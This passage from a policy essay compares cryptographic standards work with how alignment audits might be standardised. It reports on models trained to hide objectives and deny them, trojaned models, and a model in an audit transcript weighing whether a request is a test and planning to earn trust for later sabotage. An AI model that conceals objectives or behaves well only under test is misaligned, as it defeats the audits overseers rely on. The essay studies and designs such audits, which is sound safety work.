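Blind guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time, so an attacker gains almost no advantage at ε = 0.1, while at ε = 10 the person is guaranteed almost no protection. These are upper limits, and real attacks may succeed much less often.

Differential privacy has two other properties that engineers want from a guarantee. It holds whatever else the attacker knows, and the privacy losses from repeated analyses add up predictably, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 together satisfy ε = 1.

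#### What NIST leaves to the user

SP 800-226 does not set a required value of ε. In the December draft, Near and Darais (2023) considered 1 or less a conservative choice that gives strong privacy in most cases. They noted that many organisations had used values of up to 20, which might or might not give meaningful protection, and called the choice of ε an open research question. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), NIST offers only "loose starting points". When NIST released the final version, Gary Howarth, one of its authors, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness", because more noise protects people better but makes the statistics less accurate.

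The user also has to choose the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one person's data. A shop could protect each purchase or everything a customer has ever bought. The same ε gives a regular customer far less protection if the shop protects each purchase separately. The guarantee covers only what the organisation deliberately publishes, so the noise in the published figures doesn't help if someone steals the original data.

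The 2020 US census shows how hard ε can be to interpret. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for the population counts that states use to draw voting districts. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, that figure alone guarantees almost nothing. But the Bureau had converted it from a different version of differential privacy, and the conversion lost much of the original guarantee. Terada and colleagues calculated that, for an attacker limited to 1 percent false alarms, the original guarantee was as strong as ε = 4.25. That caps the attacker's detection rate at about 70 percent, whereas the published figure allows almost 100 percent. The conversion also depends on a second parameter, δ, which an organisation could choose to make its ε look better.

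Experts have not settled on acceptable values either. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 specialists, who broadly agreed on which parameters an organisation should disclose but agreed much less on the normal ranges. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) also found wide variation in the values people use. It adds that programming mistakes can weaken privacy even when ε is small, and recommends also testing the released data against real attacks.

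Without a standard, engineers copy one another's choices. In *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) observe that the few values collected in blogs and spreadsheets are becoming de facto benchmarks. They propose a public registry, hosted by NIST, that would record each organisation's choices. An existing version has more than 30 entries. A registry would make weak choices easier to spot, but it could also make them look normal if most early entries are weak.

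Near and Darais hoped their draft would be a first step towards a standard that prescribes parameters and allows certification. It took 19 years to get from the definition of differential privacy to final guidance, and there is still no required threshold. Alignment is much further from a standard. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular test, but they have no accepted formula for an upper limit on how often it will misbehave in untested situations. Alignment so far has no equivalent of ε, and even if it did, agreeing on a required value would be hard.

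### A first step or paperwork

Supporters of process standards can argue that developers need some rules now, and that nobody knows enough to write good technical ones. A premature pass mark might be worse than none, because developers would train their models to meet it, and a model can learn to pass a known test without becoming safer. A bad requirement is also difficult to change later, as NIST found with the 512-bit preimage target for SHA-3.

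Process rules can start immediately and produce some of what a technical standard will need, such as trained staff, incident reports and records of which controls failed. They can also have legal force. Under SB 53, a developer in California that publishes a framework and ignores it risks a fine, whereas previously it could drop a voluntary promise more easily. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

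The opposing argument is that an auditor of such a process certifies only that a company followed its own procedure, and a company with lax thresholds can follow them perfectly. Desai warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, leaving customers and regulators unsure what either result means. Even the far more exact tests of FIPS 140 missed the flaw in Infineon's keys. A certificate for good management is even weaker evidence of how a model will behave, but buyers may not realise this. Politicians may also think they have dealt with the problem, which would reduce the pressure to fund the harder technical work.

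There is a good case for starting with process, because the realistic alternative today is no standard at all. But the critics are right that a certificate is currently very little evidence of alignment. Rules that produce public evidence are more useful than rules that produce a certificate. Outsiders can learn something about a model from an incident report even if the developer's thresholds are poor, and they can at least object to a threshold if it is published.

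By that measure SB 53 does more than the accord, although it requires no audit. The accord's signatories are due to have minimum standards by 31 January, but these are internal, so outsiders will be able to compare them only if the companies choose to publish them.

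## Institutions that alignment methods would need

In *The AES Project*, Berson (2020) asked whether governments could use the AES competition as a model for building new hot lines between nuclear powers. Berson, a cryptologist, credits the success of AES to a clear goal, explicit requirements, efforts to build trust, and an existing community. Almost all the designers belonged to the field's main professional association, which Berson once led and which had held conferences since 1982.

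He had doubts about hot lines. He thought they probably needed no new cryptography, because governments could deliver the keys to each other by hand. The difficulty was that officers and officials from hostile states would have to work together on a system that spies might see as a legitimate target, and their governments would have to resist subverting the process.

AI developers face a milder version of this problem. They are commercial rivals who would be helping to write tests for their own products. But no alignment method is as well understood as the ciphers Berson had in mind for hot lines, so institutions would have to both find out which methods work and get people to use them.

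### From a claim to a withdrawal

A security game defines what counts as breaking a cipher, so the cipher's designers can state their security claim precisely. Nobody has such a game for the claim that a model is aligned. Navaie (2026) explains part of the reason in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. A single success can demonstrate a capability, but no finite set of tests can establish a safety claim, which is about the absence of failures across an unlimited range of inputs.

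A claim about a method can be much narrower. For example, the designers of an audit could claim that it finds a certain kind of hidden objective at least 90 percent of the time when auditors have a certain kind of access to the model, and an experiment could prove them wrong.

Navaie proposes an epistemic code, a set of eight principles for how alignment researchers should support their claims. Under the code, researchers would publish their plans in advance, report failures, match the strength of each claim to the evidence, and have outsiders attack their major results. The requirements increase with the stakes. Researchers exploring an idea would mainly have to label it as conjecture and list the uncertainties, while a company using a claim to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. Navaie calls the code a proposal, not a validated intervention. Two people independently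 scored three papers with it and mostly agreed.

Alignment methods need full specifications as much as ciphers do, because small differences in how people apply a method can change the result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then had an AI agent look for them. One technique is to give a model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, in case it reveals something it would hide in conversation. When the agent wrote these texts itself, it found the hidden behaviour about 35 percent of the time, no more often than with ordinary chat. The figure rose to 58 percent when a second model generated a wide variety of texts for it. A specification that named only the technique would allow either version.

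The next step is to find attackers. Anyone can study a published cipher, but testing an alignment method usually takes a lot of computing power and access to a model, which may be a company's private property. Outside checks seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. The sample was small and only Navaie scored it, but the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was still only 28 percent. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 percent of their safety-research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent results.

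Paid attackers also need the right to publish. In autumn 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually broad access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on what was removed. Attackers should insist on at least that right. Analysts in the AES contest had a broader one, since they could publish every attack in full.

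When full publication would be dangerous or expose trade secrets, Navaie's code allows publishing without the sensitive details, sharing them only with vetted outsiders, or releasing them later. A committee would have to sign each restriction, record it publicly and set a date or condition for reviewing it.

Someone independent then has to judge the results. The NSA stayed out of the AES competition because it was advising NIST, although Berson recalls that some NSA staff badly wanted to enter. A similar rule for alignment would let developers submit methods and supply models but bar their employees from judging.

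NIST has already judged a comparable contest. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020, paid research teams to detect trojans, backdoors that make an AI model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams sent their detectors to NIST as packaged software, which NIST ran without internet access on models the teams had never seen. NIST didn't give the teams copies of the test models because the aim was to automate the search, and people might have found the trojans by hand.

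NIST also houses CAISI, so one agency has both experience running a contest and contacts with AI developers. But CAISI depends on the developers' consent. Araujo and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Office, which also evaluates models, has a much stronger mandate because it regulates the market.

A mandate may be the easiest step to supply because existing rules could include one. The Illinois audit law and the White House accord, for example, could refer to a published method for finding hidden objectives. Conferences and government buyers could act sooner by asking for independent verification before they accept a safety paper or a product. Navaie favours such routes because a company that adopts strict rules alone pays for them while its rivals do not.

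Each new model would then need its own test. AES is the same cipher in every product, but developers keep retraining their models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, warns that human auditors may not be able to keep up. The company built AI agents to share the work and used them on its Claude 4 models. One agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person still had to review.

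Somebody has to investigate failures after release. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked systems for sharing incident information second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, and the cryptographers' review group CIRG has shown that outside experts can assess a discovery quickly. Somebody still needs to trace each incident to the alignment method that should have prevented it and warn everyone else who relies on that method.

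Withdrawing an alignment method could be faster than withdrawing DES was. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, whereas banks that used DES had to replace equipment. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Withdrawing an audit method would also cast doubt on every model that had passed it, so developers would need a second method ready.

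### A constructed example: a competition for audits

The competition described here is invented. Its purpose is to select audits that detect hidden objectives deliberately trained into language models. Each trial is a game between an organiser and an audit:

1. The organiser takes an ordinary model and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the organiser trains the model to pursue a hidden objective, such as steering users towards one company's products, and to deny having it. If it lands tails, the model gets the same amount of harmless training.
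2. The organiser seals a record of what it did and gives the audit a fixed amount of computing and fixed access to the model, for example to chat with it and read its internal calculations.
3. The audit reports whether the model has a hidden objective and, if so, describes it in one sentence.
4. Judges who don't know which team wrote the audit compare the answer with the sealed record.

Auditors miss a model's hidden objective if they clear the model or name the wrong objective. They raise a false alarm if they report a hidden objective in a harmless model.

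Teams can enter as auditors or as hiders. Auditors submit software that runs automatically, as in TrojAI. Hiders submit recipes for training hidden objectives into models, and the organiser uses these recipes to build the test. Everyone gets practice models first, and all entries become public after each round. To encourage attacks on the audits, the contest awards hiders prizes for objectives that the audits miss.

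The organiser first eliminates every audit that raises false alarms on more than 5 percent of harmless models. Even that limit is generous, because if only one model in 100 had a hidden objective, an audit that caught every one and had a 5 percent false alarm rate would flag about five harmless models for each model with a hidden objective. The organiser then ranks each remaining audit by its miss rate against the hider whose objectives it misses most often, because ranking by the average across hiders would reward audits for finding the easy objectives.

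An audit succeeds if it can tell the two kinds of model apart, whatever the hider did. This reverses the usual aim in cryptography, where a cipher succeeds if nobody can tell two encrypted messages apart. Some ciphers have security proofs, but nobody has one for audits, so the organiser has to count how often they succeed.

If an audit's miss rate is p and trials are independent, its chance of finding every hidden objective in 300 models that each have one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. An audit that misses 1 percent of hidden objectives therefore has a 4.9 percent chance of a perfect score. In general, n trials without a miss rule out miss rates above roughly 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p.

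| Independent trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million trials. That limit would still be a weak guarantee by the standards of cryptography, where an attacker who guesses a 128-bit key once has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

Independent trials are also hard to arrange. If the organiser trains ten models on each of 30 objectives, an audit may tend to find an objective in all ten models or in none. The test is then worth closer to 30 trials than 300, and the limit rises towards 9.5 percent. Cost also limits the number of models. TrojAI's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, but its three rounds on large language models used only 194 in total.

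### The 2025 auditing game

The closest real experiment was an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised in 2025. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a program that scores its answers. The organisers trained a language model on invented documents describing about 50 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. The model learned to exploit these flaws to get higher scores, and the organisers also trained it to conceal that it was doing so.

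Sheshadri and colleagues describe a game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. This was encouraging, but with four teams and one model, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. The game could not measure false alarms because its only model did have a hidden objective.

Repeating the game with people is difficult, because anyone who has played it knows the answer. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. It therefore had AI agents play, since each can start with no knowledge of earlier games. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42 percent. These results may overstate the agents'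 ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing them.

### What the results may not cover

Even in a constructed game, the success rate depends on how the organisers define success. In AuditBench, the agent made ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success. A limit of one guess would have lowered the success rate. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so AuditBench did not measure false alarms. It is also unclear what should count as a hidden objective in a model that nobody has tampered with. For example, one of the behaviours in AuditBench is flattering the user, which an ordinary assistant might also do.

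Results may not transfer from one model to another. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a different model, Llama 3.3, to have the same objective as the model in the auditing game, using a simpler training method. Having the original model write the user's next message revealed something about the reward flaws in 1.2 percent of attempts, and having it complete a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4 percent. On the replica, both rates were almost zero.

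The training method alone can greatly change how often an auditing agent succeeds. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some of the AuditBench models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations, and used a weaker and a stronger form of training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 percent of attempts with the easiest combination, documents and the weaker training, and on 22.2 percent with conversations and the stronger training. In the latter case, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which combination is most like a future model with a real hidden objective.

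TrojAI had a similar problem. In one round on language models, where the triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time, four teams' detectors perfectly separated the trojaned models from the clean ones. When researchers tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, most detectors had handled the same change well. Reese and colleagues also found that teams had tuned their detectors to the details of each round.

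The largest gap is between planted objectives and natural ones, which arise unintentionally in ordinary training. The 1 percent limit in the constructed competition applies only to objectives like those the hiders supplied. Nobody has a collection of natural objectives to sample fairly. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural behaviour could be more spread out and harder to find.

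Models that the organiser believes are harmless may also have flaws the organiser doesn't know about. TrojAI's clean models sometimes had what its researchers called natural trojans, accidental weaknesses that could come from shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. These looked like real trojans and caused many false alarms. An audit competition could have the same problem, and its judges might penalise an audit for finding an objective that the model really had.

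A model may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. In an audit transcript published by Anthropic, a model built to sabotage the company considers whether a request is a test, and notes that refusing could earn it trust for later sabotage. AES can't behave differently during a test, because it always gives the same output for the same key and input. Hiders could train models to behave well whenever the models suspect a test, and the organiser could measure how often audits still caught these models. But that would not show whether a real model had passed its audit by behaving well only for the test.

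### The speed of AI progress

The AES process took 59 months from the first announcement to the final standard. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tracked the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. In November 2026, when the best public models were at about 27 hours, they estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double about 16 times during a contest as long as the AES process. That is a 65,536-fold increase, to 1.8 million hours, or almost 900 years of full-time work.

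This calculation illustrates how slow the AES process is compared with AI development, and is not a forecast. It assumes a constant pace for almost five years, but progress could speed up or slow down. The measurement also comes mainly from software tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A model that can handle tasks a thousand times as long also need not be a thousand times as hard to audit, especially as auditors can use better models too.

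But slower progress or a shorter contest would not remove the problem. An AES-length contest would still span eight doublings at half the current pace, and a one-year contest at the current pace would span more than three, about a tenfold increase. Organisers would therefore have to keep testing on new models, and any standard they published would need an expiry date.

### Four possible designs

A competition like NIST's would concentrate scarce experts on one question and compare all the methods under the same conditions. TrojAI shows that this is feasible for AI models. It also found that combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from one team, which no single team could have discovered. But a competition needs a question whose answers can be scored, and it can only rank the methods that people enter. It would work well for finding planted objectives, but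 not for deciding which training method gives a model good goals, at least until someone can measure how good a model's goals are.

An institution modeled on the IETF would publish a method as a versioned document and revise it whenever somebody found a flaw. The six-month expiry of Internet-Drafts would suit a method that depends on current models. The weakness is in decision-making, because developers employ many of the people who understand these methods, and their staff could easily outnumber everyone else in a working group. The dispute over ML-KEM showed how hard it is to convince a suspicious minority that the chairs have judged consensus fairly.

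A standing incident panel could start work right away, without a definition of alignment or a pass mark, because it would start from a known failure and ask which checks had failed to catch it. However, it would learn only from failures that people notice, so it would have nothing to investigate if a model successfully concealed its objective.

Licensed auditors could do the routine testing of each new model, as laboratories test cryptographic modules for FIPS 140. The licence should bar a firm from assessing controls it helped design. But until auditors have a specified method to apply, their audits would be little better evidence than today's process certificates.

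A combination of these institutions makes the most sense. The incident panel should come first, because it needs the least in place beforehand and would collect real failures for everyone else to study. Meanwhile, NIST or a similar body could run audit competitions in rounds of a few months, with new models each round. The best methods could go into versioned documents, and licensing would follow once those documents were exact enough for two auditors to get the same result. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, which leaves little time to write the first documents.

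### Early standards, captured auditors and false assurance

Critics could object that it is too early to standardise methods that work this poorly. AuditBench supports the worry that developers would train their models to pass the tests. Training its models not to confess their hidden behaviours made them do so much less often, but did not remove the behaviours.

A cipher can be public because its key is secret, but audits have no equivalent of a key. The closest substitutes are test scenarios that the auditor generates afresh each time and models that only the organiser has seen, though nobody can measure the protection either gives in bits. The first documents should therefore standardise how to run and report a test, and leave open which audit developers must use. NIST could withdraw or replace a test format much more easily than a required audit that every company had trained against.

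Developers could also capture the process. They own the models, pay many of the researchers and can choose auditors they expect to be lenient. Anthropic ran the 2025 auditing game, and its staff helped write AuditBench. Both papers reported their weaknesses, but a standard should not depend on the goodwill of the companies it covers. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair showed the danger of a standards body relying on an interested party for expertise.

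Navaie's useful remedy is to choose by lottery which important claims an outside team must verify, so that a developer can't offer only its strongest results for checking. A public body could also assign each model an auditor at random, paid from a common fund that developers contribute to, so that auditors would have less reason to please a developer. Auditors should disclose any special access they had and anything the developer made them leave out.

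The last objection is that a certificate would make people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. Navaie accepts that nobody can certify an open-ended AI system as safe, and aims instead for claims that outsiders can reconstruct and challenge. A certificate could make such claims if it stated only what the auditor had found. It might read: "On 3 March, this audit found no hidden objective in version 4.1 of the model. In 300 independent trials on planted objectives, it missed none, so its miss rate for objectives of that kind is probably below 1 percent. Its miss rate for natural objectives is unknown." The standard should require the last sentence, because few companies would want to publish it.
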